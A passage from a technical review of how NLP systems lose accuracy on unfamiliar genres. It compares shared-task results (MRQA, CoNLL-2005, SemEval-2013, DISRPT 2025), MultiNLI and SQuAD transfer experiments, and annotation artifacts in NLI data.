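Five of these datasets use a kind of text that was also in the training data: four use Wikipedia and one uses web snippets. If unfamiliar text were the main problem, systems should have done better on these five. D-Net averaged 72.3 on them and 72.6 on the other seven, while the BERT Large baseline averaged 61.7 and 61.8. The comparison is crude because the datasets differ in many other ways, but it doesn't suggest that unfamiliar text caused most of the loss.

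Some of the loss comes from the questions themselves. Both systems scored higher on RelationExtraction and QAST than on the training datasets, even though QAST uses transcribed lectures, which are unlike anything in the training data. RelationExtraction has passages of about 30 words and questions built from templates. RACE, at the other end of the range, is one of four datasets that were originally multiple-choice. The organisers removed the answer options, and they acknowledge that this can leave several correct answers in the passage when the official key lists only one. A system can therefore lose points for a correct answer.

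The drop in score caused by a new genre could therefore be larger or smaller than the average gap of 13.5 points, by an unknown amount. The ranking of the systems is more reliable, since they all answered the same questions and a hard dataset lowers every system's score.

Fisch and colleagues also tried to close the gap with a little data from the target datasets. They reasoned that if a few examples were enough to fix a model's performance, the training data had lacked variety and the model itself was probably sound. They fine-tuned the BERT Large baseline separately on the development questions of each of the six datasets that had them. RACE had 674 questions, RelationExtraction had 2,948, and the others had about 1,500 each.

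Average F1 on these datasets rose by 4.6 points, from 57.4 to about 62. D-Net scored 68.9 without this extra training, and the fine-tuned baseline matched it only on RelationExtraction. The baseline remained about 14 points below its in-domain score of 76.3. Either 1,500 examples are too few to learn the conventions of a new dataset, or much of the remaining difference exists because these questions are harder.

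### CoNLL-2005: from newspaper to fiction

An older competition came much closer to changing only the genre. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2005 Shared Task* (Carreras and Màrquez, 2005) reports on 19 systems for semantic role labelling, the task of finding the phrases that say who did what to whom for each verb. In one example sentence, Radio Free Europe plays Western rock to attract younger listeners, so for the verb "attract", "Radio Free Europe" is the attractor and "younger listeners" are those attracted. An answer counts only if both the role and the exact boundaries of the phrase are right.

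All the systems learned from about 40,000 sentences of the *Wall Street Journal*. The organisers tested them on 2,416 other sentences from the newspaper and on 426 sentences from the general fiction in the Brown corpus, a collection of American prose from 1961. The PropBank project supplied the role annotations for both sources.

| | Newspaper F1 | Fiction F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | 79.44 | 67.75 | −11.69 |
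| Average of 19 systems | 74.11 | 63.43 | −10.69 |
| Weakest system on the newspaper | 66.73 | 58.60 | −8.13 |
| Baseline of seven simple rules | 37.14 | 43.30 | +6.16 |
| Charniak's parser | 88.25 | 80.84 | −7.41 |
| Collins's parser | 85.41 | 82.00 | −3.41 |

The baseline serves as a control because it uses rules such as "label the first noun phrase before the verb as the agent" and learned nothing from the newspaper. It did better on the fiction than on the newspaper, so the fiction was not harder for every system. The trained systems lost more than 10 points because what they had learned from the newspaper transferred badly.

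Carreras and Màrquez attributed most of the drop in accuracy on the fiction to the parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of each sentence before the role labeller processes it. The parsers had also been trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, and their mistakes on the fiction caused mistakes in role labelling. Of the two main parsers, Charniak's was almost three points better on the newspaper but more than one point worse on the fiction. A team that chose its parser by in-domain score, as most teams apparently did, would have picked the less accurate one for fiction.

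The parsers may not be the whole explanation. The organisers themselves allow that teams may have designed features that suited the newspaper too closely.

As in MRQA, the systems ranked similarly on both tests. The correlation between the two scores is 0.96, and the top four systems finished in the same order. The order changed more among the lower-ranked systems, where the last four on the fiction test scored within a quarter of a point of one another.

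The slope, however, is 0.84, meaning that a system one point better on the newspaper was only 0.84 points better on the fiction, so stronger systems tended to lose slightly more. MRQA had the opposite pattern. A strong correlation lets us predict out-of-domain scores within one competition, but because the slopes differ, the formula from one competition can't be reused in another.

### SemEval-2013 Task 7: new questions and new subjects

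In-domain scores were a poor guide to out-of-domain scores in *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, a competition on grading school science answers organised by Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013). The task is closely related to natural language inference, and the competition was also the eighth in a series on recognising textual entailment. A system sees a question, a reference answer and a student's answer, and gives the student's answer one of five labels. If the reference answer to a question about separating salt from water is "The water was evaporated, leaving the salt", a student who writes "The water dried up and left the salt" is correct. The other four labels are for answers that are incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant or not about science.

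One of the two datasets, SciEntsBank, has about 10,000 answers to 197 questions in 15 science modules. Dzikovska and colleagues divided its test data into three parts:

- **Unseen answers** are new answers to questions for which the training data already contains graded answers.
- **Unseen questions** come from the same science modules, but the training data contains no answers to them.
- **Unseen domains** are three entire modules that the organisers left out of the training data.

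The table shows F1 for the five-label version, averaged over the labels, weighted by label frequency, and multiplied by 100. ETS, an American testing organisation, has two rows because its two runs had very different results.

| System | Unseen answers | Unseen questions | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS, run 2 | 62.5 | 35.6 | 43.4 |
| CoMeT | 59.8 | 29.9 | 25.2 |
| UKP-BIU | 59.0 | 39.7 | 40.7 |
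| SoftCardinality | 53.7 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| ETS, run 1 | 53.5 | 48.7 | 44.7 |
| EHUALM | 52.5 | 44.6 | 43.7 |
| LIMSIILES | 41.9 | 45.6 | 42.2 |
| CELI | 37.2 | 38.9 | 36.7 |
| CNGL | 26.6 | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Average | 49.6 | 40.2 | 39.2 |
| Word-overlap baseline | 43.5 | 40.2 | 39.6 |

CoMeT came second on unseen answers and last on unseen domains. SoftCardinality came fourth on unseen answers and first on both of the other tests. The correlation between results on unseen answers and unseen domains is only 0.32. The unseen-answers test has 540 items, so each score has a margin of error of about four points, but CoMeT's score fell by nearly 35.

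On average, systems lost 9.4 points when the questions were new and only one more point when the whole module was new. Scores on unseen questions also predicted scores on unseen domains well, with a correlation of 0.87. New questions probably lowered scores because a system can grade a new answer to a familiar question by comparing it with answers that teachers have already graded, but it has no such answers for a new question, even on a familiar subject. On the second dataset, where all the questions concern electricity, the second ETS run came first on both unseen answers and unseen questions, so its approach did not always fail on new questions.

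In the two-label version (correct or incorrect), a small drop in scores didn't guarantee a stable ranking. Scores fell by an average of only about three points from unseen answers to unseen domains, but the correlation between the two was 0.16. The second ETS run ranked second on unseen answers and last on unseen domains.

### DISRPT 2025: eight genres chosen to be unusual

*The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition that allows a comparison with much newer models. The competition had three tasks about how the parts of a text fit together. Segmentation means cutting a text into clause-like units. Connective detection means finding words such as "because" that link them. In relation classification, the system is given two units and chooses one of 17 labels for their relation,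 such as cause, contrast or concession.

Two of the English corpora, GUM and GENTLE, share an annotation scheme. *GUM Corpus V10* lists 16 genres in the training data of GUM, which comes from Georgetown University, including fiction, news, letters, podcasts, courtroom transcripts and Reddit discussions. GENTLE has only test data. Aoyama, Behzad and colleagues (*GENTLE*, 2023) built it from eight genres that they chose to be as different as possible from those in GUM: dictionary entries, esports commentary, legal documents, medical notes, poetry, mathematical proofs, course syllabuses and threat letters. It contains only 26 documents, with about 18,000 words and punctuation marks in total.

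Both corpora have relation labels in two frameworks, eRST and PDTB, which differ in which parts of a text they connect. The table shows the relation classification accuracy that the organisers measured when they reran the five systems.

| System | eRST, GUM | eRST, GENTLE | PDTB, GUM | PDTB, GENTLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeDisCo | 76.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 67.3 |
| HITS | 67.3 | 62.4 | 67.9 | 64.9 |
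| DiscReT | 64.2 | 53.5 | 69.3 | 64.3 |
| CLaC | 62.1 | 54.0 | 66.2 | 63.1 |
| SeCoRel | 58.8 | 50.1 | 63.7 | 55.5 |

The systems scored an average of 8.1 points lower on GENTLE than on GUM in the first framework and 5.1 points lower in the second. The PDTB part of GENTLE has only 786 relations, so a gap there must be about four points to be distinguished from chance, and the gaps for HITS and CLaC are smaller than that. In each framework, one pair of systems with adjacent ranks on GUM switched places on GENTLE. DeDisCo, which fine-tuned a language model with about four billion parameters, scored highest on both corpora in both frameworks, with a clear lead on GUM and a smaller one on GENTLE.

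The systems had some exposure to these genres in training. The rules required a single model for all the datasets in a task, so the teams also trained on corpora in other languages and annotation schemes, some of which included medical or scientific text. The losses might have been larger without that exposure.

The other two tasks had much smaller gaps. When the organisers supplied sentence boundaries and grammatical analyses, the three segmentation systems lost one point on average, and the best of them did slightly better on GENTLE. All three connective detection systems scored higher on GENTLE, by between half a point and about six points. Words like "because" look the same in a threat letter as in a news article, whereas recognising an unmarked relation between two sentences depends more on what the text is about.

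Segmentation became harder when systems had to find the sentence boundaries themselves. SeCoRel, which used hand-written rules for this, fell from 91.8 on GUM to 82.9 on GENTLE. DiscUT, which used a pretrained model, fell from 91.3 to 87.7, so it was slightly behind SeCoRel on familiar genres but almost five points ahead on new ones. As with the parsers in 2005, a weakness in an early step did little harm until the genre changed.

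Aoyama and colleagues had found something similar with an earlier segmentation system. It scored 2.6 points lower on GENTLE than on GUM when given human-made grammatical analyses, and 5.2 points lower when given automatic ones.

They also measured how well people agree on these texts, which helps to distinguish genres that are only unfamiliar to a parser from those that people find difficult too. For about a tenth of GENTLE, a second person marked how each word connects to the rest of its sentence. The table shows the percentage of words for which this person and an automatic parser trained on GUM each matched the official annotation.

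| Genre | Second annotator | Parser |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 88.4 | 87.6 |
| Esports commentary | 81.6 | 79.4 |
| Dictionary entries | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| Mathematical proofs | 83.6 | 50.7 |
| All eight genres | 84.7 | 76.2 |

In poetry the parser did about as well as the second annotator, so the unfamiliar genre can explain little of its error. In proofs it was 33 points worse than a person, which suggests that it failed to generalise. Dictionary entries were hard for both. An average over the eight genres doesn't show these differences, and another choice of unusual genres could easily have given a much larger or smaller gap.

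### The competitions side by side

The drops below are averages over systems. They are in F1 points, except for RepEval and DISRPT relation classification, where they are in accuracy points. The correlations are between in-domain and out-of-domain scores.

| Competition | What changed | Average drop | Correlation | Did the ranking hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2005 | Newspaper to fiction, same annotation scheme | 10.7 | 0.96 | Yes at the top, less so lower down |
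| SemEval-2013 Task 7, five labels | New questions in new science modules | 10.4 | 0.32 | No, second place fell to last |
| RepEval 2017 | Source of the premises, same way of writing hypotheses | −0.1 | 0.99 | Yes, one swap |
| MRQA 2019 | Source text, question style and labelling | 13.5 | 0.99 | Yes, three swaps |
| DISRPT 2025, eRST relations | 16 genres to 8 unusual ones, same scheme | 8.1 | 0.96 | Yes, one swap |
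| DISRPT 2025, PDTB relations | As above | 5.1 | 0.87 | Yes, one swap |
| DISRPT 2025, segmentation with sentence boundaries supplied | As above | 1.0 | Only three systems | Yes |

System rankings in RepEval followed the general pattern, but the drop in accuracy was unusually small. Training on several genres may have helped, since the systems in CoNLL-2005 were trained on a single newspaper and lost more. Variety can't fully explain the difference, though, because systems trained on GUM, which covers 16 genres, still lost 5 to 8 points on relations. The unseen genres in MultiNLI are also less unusual than those in GENTLE, since fundraising letters and popular linguistics are ordinary prose.

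The tasks also differed in how much of the input came from the new genre. All of it did in CoNLL-2005 and DISRPT, but only the premise did in MultiNLI, so the change would hardly have affected a system that relied mainly on the hypothesis.

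## Controlled experiments that change only the source text

Models scored nearly the same on seen and unseen genres at RepEval. They may lose no accuracy on unseen genres, or the unseen genres may be easier by enough to offset a loss. To find out which is true, researchers have to score two models on the same genre, one trained with data from that genre and one trained without it.

### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

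Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, set out the arithmetic. Take a model trained on a source genre S and applied to a target genre T. Write SS for its score on S and ST for its score on T. Write TT for the score on T of the same kind of model trained on T. The usual gap is SS − ST. The transfer loss, which Calderon and colleagues call the target drop, is TT − ST. It measures what the model loses because it had no training data from T. The two are related by

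SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT)

The last term is the difference in difficulty between the genres. It measures difficulty fairly only if both genres have equally large and equally useful training sets.

In *UDApter*, Malik, Kashyap and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on one MultiNLI genre at a time, with 69,600 pairs per genre, and tested it on 1,940 other pairs. Their metric was F1, which is close to accuracy when the three labels are about equally common. Trained on Fiction, BERT scored 78.6 on Fiction and 79.0 on Government, so it seemed to lose nothing. But BERT trained on Government scored 82.2 on Government, so the transfer loss was 3.2 (82.2 − 79.0). The gap was only −0.4 (78.6 − 79.0) because Government is the easier genre, and the difference in difficulty of −3.6 (78.6 − 82.2) hid the whole loss.

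Difficulty can also make a small loss look large. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, split a reading comprehension dataset by news outlet. The table shows the percentage of answers that DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, got exactly right.

| Trained on | Tested on CNN | Tested on Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 45.0 | 34.8 |
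| Daily Mail | 43.9 | 36.7 |

The model trained on CNN scores 10.2 points lower on the Daily Mail than on CNN, and the model trained on the Daily Mail scores 7.2 points higher on CNN than on the Daily Mail. These gaps partly reflect the difference in difficulty between the outlets. Comparing the two models on the same outlet removes that difference and shows a smaller transfer loss, with training on the other outlet lowering the score by 1.1 points on CNN and 1.9 on the Daily Mail. Averaged over both directions, the gap and the transfer loss are both 1.5 points. The two averages are always equal when every genre serves equally often as source and target, because the differences in difficulty cancel out.

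Calderon and colleagues trained models on each of the five MultiNLI genres that have training data, using 50,000 pairs per genre, and tested them on all five. RoBERTa Large averaged 89.3 on the genre it had trained on and 87.8 on the others, a transfer loss of 1.5 points. The smaller RoBERTa Base lost 2.6 points. For RoBERTa Large, the largest gap for any pair of genres was 4.8 points, but the largest transfer loss was 2.9.

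Across their fine-tuned models, differences in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variation in the gap between one pair of genres and another. They accounted for only 6% of the variation in the transfer loss. The gap was also the noisier of the two measures, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points against 1.3. If source and target come from the same pool of genres, SS and TT vary equally, and

Var(SS − ST) − Var(TT − ST) = 2 [Cov(TT, ST) − Cov(SS, ST)]

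The gap is therefore noisier when the score on a new genre (ST) follows that genre's own difficulty more closely than it follows the score on the training genre (SS). This was clearly the case in MultiNLI, where the rank correlation of ST was 0.82 with TT, the score of a model trained and tested on the new genre, and −0.28 with SS.

A single model's score on its training genre therefore poorly predicted which other genres it would do well on. This is compatible with the high correlations in the competitions, which compare many models on the same two test sets.

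### MultiNLI accuracy by genre

MultiNLI's official split doesn't allow this comparison, because the five unseen genres have no training sets. But the accuracies Williams and colleagues report for each genre show how much difficulty could matter. The table lists these accuracies for the model that sums word vectors and for ESIM, which compares the two sentences word by word. Agreement is the percentage of individual annotators' labels that match the official label.

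| Genre | In training data | Agreement | Sum of word vectors | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Yes | 89.4 | 67.5 | 73.0 |
| Government | Yes | 87.4 | 67.5 | 74.8 |
| Slate | Yes | 87.1 | 60.6 | 67.9 |
| Telephone | Yes | 88.3 | 63.7 | 72.2 |
| Travel | Yes | 89.9 | 64.6 | 73.7 |
| *Average, seen* | | 88.4 | 64.8 | 72.3 |
| 9/11 | No | 90.1 | 63.2 | 71.9 |
| Face-to-face | No | 89.5 | 66.3 | 71.2 |
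| Letters | No | 90.1 | 68.3 | 74.7 |
| OUP | No | 88.1 | 62.8 | 71.7 |
| Verbatim | No | 87.3 | 62.7 | 71.9 |
| *Average, unseen* | | 89.0 | 64.7 | 72.3 |

ESIM averages 72.3% across the genres in each half, seen and unseen (the paper's overall figure for the unseen half is 72.1%). Yet it scores only 67.9% on Slate, which it trained on, and 74.7% on Letters, which it did not. The gap between the halves therefore depends heavily on which genres are left out of training. If Slate and Letters swapped places and kept their scores, the average would be 73.7% on seen genres and 70.9% on unseen ones, a gap of 2.8 points. The actual gap would probably be larger, since ESIM would then train on Letters instead of Slate.

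The unseen genres may have been slightly easier than the seen ones. Annotators agreed on them more often, by 0.6 points on average. Slate, a seen genre, has the lowest agreement of all ten, and Letters and the 9/11 report, both unseen, share the highest. This fits the idea that the official division hides a small loss in accuracy on unseen genres, but agreement between people is a weak guide to difficulty for a model. Its correlation with ESIM's accuracy across the ten genres is only 0.41, and ESIM's best genre, Government, has the third-lowest agreement.

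### Training on one genre at a time

Williams and colleagues also trained the word-vector model separately on each genre. On every genre with training data, the model trained on that genre was the most accurate. So even a model that ignores word order was less accurate when it was trained on one genre and tested on another, although when it was trained on all five, its average accuracy was almost the same on seen and unseen genres.

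The size of the loss depended on the genres. The model trained on Telephone was the best on Face-to-face, with 63%, nearly one point more than it scored on Telephone. The model trained on Slate was the best on the 9/11 report (55.6%) and Verbatim (57.2%). Slate was hard for every model, with an average accuracy of 57.5%. Williams and colleagues suggest that its wide range of topics makes it hard, but also forces a model trained on it to be broadly capable.

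More recent results with BERT are consistent with this. *MixedPEFT* (Rawhani, Karaboğa and colleagues, 2026) trained BERT on labelled pairs from one genre and tested it on another, for all 20 combinations of the five training genres. The method also trains the model to fill in missing words in unlabelled text from the target genre, so that genre was not completely unseen. The table compares the averages for the best variant with those for BERT trained on labelled pairs from the target genre.

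| Tested on | Trained on the same genre | Trained on another genre | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 78.6 | 75.5 | 3.1 |
| Government | 82.2 | 80.5 | 1.7 |
| Slate | 74.1 | 72.8 | 1.3 |
| Telephone | 78.4 | 76.5 | 1.9 |
| Travel | 81.8 | 76.7 | 5.1 |
| Average | 79.0 | 76.4 | 2.6 |

The model trained on the target genre scored higher in 19 of the 20 combinations, and the remaining one was practically a tie. Some of the difference may come from the training method, since Rawhani and colleagues updated only 7% of the model's parameters, while training the same-genre models updated all of them. But the average difference is close to the 2.6 points that Calderon and colleagues found for RoBERTa Base using the same training method throughout.

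Slate is the hardest of the five genres even for a model trained on it, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the low scores on it. It is also the best genre to train on. Models trained on Slate lost an average of 1.5 points on the other four genres, compared with 2.4 to 3.1 points for models trained on any other genre. The only near-tie was a model trained on Slate and tested on Government.

These results change how one should interpret an experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, who trained models only on the Telephone genre and tested them on two genres that had no training data.

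| Model | Telephone | Letters | Face-to-face |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 77.5 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| BERT Base | 81.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| BERT Large | 84.0 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| RoBERTa | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.4 |

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that pretrained models can withstand such shifts in genre. The three larger models were trained on telephone calls but did slightly better on fundraising letters. This is weak evidence of perfect generalisation, because Letters is probably easier than Telephone. ESIM, which had training data from Telephone and none from Letters, also scored 2.5 points higher on Letters. Face-to-face is a mild test of generalisation because it is the genre most like Telephone.

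Where the comparison is possible, models trained on Telephone are less accurate on another genre than models trained on that genre. In the results of Rawhani and colleagues, BERT trained on Telephone scored 78.4 on Telephone and 79.8 on Government, a gain of 1.4 points by the usual gap. But a model trained on Government scored 82.2 on Government, so the transfer loss was 2.4 points. On Travel, the transfer loss was 6.0 points.

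### Pretraining and model size

Hendrycks and colleagues compared thirteen models on seven datasets and found that pretrained Transformers (the family that includes BERT and RoBERTa) usually have smaller gaps than older models. The contrast was starkest on a task where models rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of an LSTM trained on image captions had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings on new image captions, but only 0.38 on video captions. RoBERTa's correlation was 0.94 on both.

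For older models, a good score on familiar film reviews could be a badly misleading guide to accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on long amateur reviews and tested them on short extracts from professional ones. One LSTM scored 89.9% on the amateur reviews and 63.7% on the professional ones. A model that used only word counts scored lower on the amateur reviews, at 85.9%, but almost 15 points higher on the professional ones, at 78.3%. RoBERTa's score fell only from 94.3% to 91.0%. The two sets of reviews come from different datasets, so they don't differ only in genre.

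The reason pretraining helps is less clear. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large, and one of the main differences between them is that RoBERTa was pretrained on more text. Hendrycks and colleagues credit larger and more varied pretraining data, but quantity can't be the whole explanation, they note, because BERT was pretrained on roughly 3 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the text used to train the GloVe vectors in some of the older models. They suggest that the pretraining task itself, which requires no human labels, may also contribute.

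They also found that larger versions of BERT and of a related model, ALBERT, did not have smaller gaps. Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger fine-tuned models lost less, especially on classification tasks such as NLI. Their evidence for MultiNLI is better because averaging over all 20 pairs of genres cancels out differences in difficulty. The two studies agree more on compression. DistilBERT, which was trained to imitate a larger BERT, was the only one of the four models in the Telephone experiment to lose more than a point on both unseen genres.

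### The SQuAD replication

The genre effects in MultiNLI are small, mostly one to three points. A similarly controlled experiment in question answering found much larger effects. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD, each from a different source. SQuAD, one of the MRQA training datasets, takes its passages from Wikipedia.

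One new test set used Wikipedia again, with 48 articles from the same list as SQuAD's, none of them in its training or development data. The others used *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Miller and colleagues matched the passage lengths to SQuAD's. They hired workers on the same crowdsourcing marketplace and gave them the same instructions, interface, time per task and inflation-adjusted pay. One worker wrote and answered up to five questions on each passage, and at least two others then answered them.

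The procedure departed from the original in two small ways. Workers covered at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article, and an intermediary platform from 2016 no longer existed. The new Wikipedia set serves as a control for these differences. If scores fell on Reddit questions but not on new Wikipedia questions, the cause would have to be the text.

The control also answers a worry about SQuAD itself. By 2020, teams had been submitting systems to its leaderboard for almost four years, and they could have tuned them to the quirks of one test set. Let S be the original test set and D the distribution it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its distribution. If L is a model's average loss, or error, the difference between the two results has three parts:

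L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the advantage a model has on S because its makers used S to choose it. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of changing the source. The third is sampling error in the new test set, which was about ±0.6 F1 points for the new Wikipedia questions. When D and D′ are both Wikipedia, the distribution gap should be close to zero, so any difference larger than sampling error is due to adaptivity.

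Miller and colleagues then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard, using the exact settings from their original submissions. To measure how hard the questions were for people, the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from the original development set. Each first practised on 500 training questions and checked the answers. They scored 95.1 on the original questions, the same as the best model. All drops in the table are measured from the original SQuAD scores.

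| New test set | Questions | Models' drop, F1 | Models' drop, exact match | Humans' drop, F1 | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 24.8 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

On new Wikipedia questions, the models' scores fell by 1.5 points on average and people's fell by 2.7, so the new questions were probably a little harder than the original ones. Years of competition on the same test set had hardly inflated the models' scores. On text from Reddit and Amazon, the models' scores fell about five times as much as people's did.

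The new Wikipedia set is arguably a better baseline than the original, because the researchers collected it in the same way as the other three. Compared with their scores on that set, the models scored 2.3 points lower on the *New York Times*, 12.5 lower on Reddit and 15.9 lower on Amazon. People scored 2.6 points higher on the *New York Times*, 0.2 lower on Reddit and 0.3 lower on Amazon. If the *New York Times* set was as much easier for the models as it was for people, the change of source lowered their scores by nearly five points, and the difference in difficulty again hid part of that loss.

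The experiment has no score for a model trained on questions about Reddit or Amazon text, so the human scores serve as an imperfect substitute. The human participants were few, highly educated and practised, and had presumably read plenty of online reviews. A model trained on Amazon questions might still score lower on them than a model trained on Wikipedia questions scores on Wikipedia. But the human results rule out the possibility that the Reddit and Amazon questions are unanswerable, or that their official answers are mostly wrong.

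Miller and colleagues tested whether the new questions were harder in several other ways. For each model, they computed F1 on the original data separately for each type of answer, such as dates, people or places. They then reweighted these scores by how common each type was in the new data. If Reddit questions were harder because of the types of answer they asked for, the reweighted score would fall as much as the real one. It fell by two or three points, while the real score fell by 14.0. The same calculation predicted a drop of 1.9 points on Reddit from differences in grammatical structure between question and answer, and almost no drop from the kind of reasoning required, which the researchers labelled by hand in 192 questions per set.

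The researchers inspected the Amazon questions and removed faulty ones. This changed the models' average score by less than 0.1 points, so badly written questions were not the cause either.

SQuAD scores predicted the new scores well despite the large drops. R², the share of the variation in the new scores that a linear fit on the SQuAD scores accounts for, ranges from 0.89 to 0.99. Transforming the scores to stretch differences near 0 and 100 raises the two lowest R² values to 0.94. As in MRQA, the slopes for Reddit and Amazon are well above 1, so better models dropped less. BiDAF, an older system, fell from 77.2 to 56.2, while BERT Large fell from 92.7 to 80.8.

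The prediction was less reliable for the highest-scoring models. Two versions of XLNet scored 95.1 and 94.9 on SQuAD, but 81.7 and 85.7 on Amazon. The version with the higher SQuAD score also lost nearly 10 F1 points and 40 exact-match points on the *New York Times*, where BERT lost about two F1 points. Miller and colleagues suspected unusual characters or punctuation in the newspaper text, but converting them to standard ones did not remove the drop.

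### Later models on the same questions

Large drops persisted in later models. *Generative Data Augmentation using LLMs improves Distributional Robustness in Question Answering* (2023) reports that a model trained on SQuAD scored 90.4 on SQuAD, 89.4 on new Wikipedia questions and 86.4 on the *New York Times*, but only 80.1 on Reddit and 79.9 on Amazon, about 10 points below its SQuAD score. When the same model was trained on machine-generated questions instead, it dropped about seven points on Reddit and Amazon, but it scored only 79.5 on SQuAD and was worse on all five test sets.

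Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested over 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on the four new SQuAD sets and eleven datasets from MRQA. Nearly all the models did worse on this collection than on SQuAD. Among models fine-tuned in the usual way, architecture made no difference to performance on the collection once SQuAD scores were taken into account, and size made little. Methods designed to improve robustness did not noticeably help either.

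The exceptions were models that had seen few or no SQuAD examples, some working from instructions alone and others from a handful of examples in the prompt. The best model that learned from prompt examples was more than 10 points worse on SQuAD than the best fine-tuned model, but about equally good on the other datasets. GPT-type models were less robust after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples than after fine-tuning on 16. Learning a single source thoroughly seems to be one reason the gap is large. Eleven of the fifteen other datasets also differ from SQuAD in their questions or labelling, so these results don't isolate the effect of genre.

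Calderon and colleagues ran a small comparison of the same sort on MultiNLI, using the Fiction, Telephone and Travel genres. They gave GPT-4 four examples in the prompt, either from the same genre as the test pair or from a different one. It scored 87.0 with examples from the same genre and 86.0 with examples from a different one. With only 200 test pairs per genre, a one-point difference could easily be chance.

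### Why SQuAD and MultiNLI differ

Both experiments keep the task and the method of writing examples nearly constant, but accuracy drops by 14 and 17 points in one and doesn't drop in the other. Three differences between the experiments could explain this.

The kind of text accounts well for the pattern within SQuAD. Scores fell little on the *New York Times*, which is edited prose like Wikipedia, and a lot on Reddit posts and product reviews, which are informal and mostly unedited. In NLI, informal text lowered scores much less. In the results of Rawhani and colleagues, models trained on government documents or travel guides lost about three points on telephone conversations. Models trained on government documents lost more, 4.8 points, on travel guides, although both genres are edited. Transcribed speech is not the same as a Reddit post, but MultiNLI has nothing closer.

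SQuAD models also learn from a single source, whereas standard MultiNLI models learn from five. Variety seems to help in NLI, where the wide-ranging Slate was the best single genre to train on. But RoBERTa models trained on one NLI genre still lost only 1.5 to 2.6 points on average, so the number of sources can't explain most of the difference. Results from question answering also suggest this. Miller and colleagues tested systems from the MRQA competition, which had trained on five datasets besides SQuAD. The best of these, Delphi, beat every SQuAD model on Reddit and Amazon, but many of the others were no more robust than models trained on SQuAD alone, and all of them scored well below people.

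The remaining possible explanation is the form of the answer. An NLI model chooses among three labels, so guessing is right about a third of the time. A question-answering model has to find a phrase in the unfamiliar text, and a random phrase is almost always wrong. This difference in chance accuracy accounts for part of the contrast. If guessing counts as 0 and perfect accuracy as 100, every NLI loss becomes 1.5 times as large. The average loss grows from 2.6 points to about four, and the loss on Travel grows to almost eight, which is still far below the drops on Reddit and Amazon.

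Having to find the exact phrase seems to make the task harder. On Amazon reviews, exact-match scores fell by 24.8 points and F1 by 17.4, which suggests that models often found part of the answer but got its boundaries wrong. But some changes of text barely affect scores. Calderon and colleagues divided a later version of SQuAD into six topics, such as history and technology, and trained RoBERTa Large on one topic at a time. The model averaged 82.0 on the topic it had trained on and 81.7 on the others.

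A question-answering model can move between Wikipedia topics almost without loss, and an NLI model loses only a few points when it moves from edited prose to conversation. The large drops occurred where a model trained only on an encyclopedia had to find phrases in informal writing. The most plausible explanation is that unfamiliar writing and the need to find an exact phrase compound each other. A reader can miss some of the wording in a rambling review and still judge whether a statement fits it, but needs that wording to mark an answer in the text. The existing data can't confirm this, because MultiNLI has no premises from Reddit or product reviews, and the new SQuAD sets have no training questions with which to measure the transfer loss directly.

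## Tests that remove shortcuts common to both test sets

Largely the same crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the seen and unseen genres of MultiNLI, so phrasing patterns that revealed the label could have kept accuracy similar across genres. This is the main alternative to the explanation that Nangia and colleagues gave for the RepEval result. Testing it requires removing these shortcuts and measuring the remaining accuracy.

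### Clues in the hypotheses

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, call such patterns annotation artifacts. To find out how common these artifacts are, they trained fastText, a simple classifier that works mainly from single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. If the hypotheses contained no clues, a classifier that never saw the premise could do no better than always choosing the most common label. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, ran a similar experiment with classifiers that could use only a list of words, or of phrases up to three words long, that hint at the label. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

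| Classifier without the premise | SNLI | MultiNLI, seen genres | MultiNLI, unseen genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Telling words (Liu and colleagues) | 60.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| Telling phrases (Liu and colleagues) | 64.4 | 52.9 | 52.9 |

FastText beat always guessing the most common label by 18.5 points in the seen genres and 17.1 in the unseen ones, so it kept more than nine tenths of its advantage. The phrase classifier lost nothing. A system that ignored the premise would therefore look about as independent of genre as the RepEval entries did.

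To identify the clues, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) p(label) ) ]

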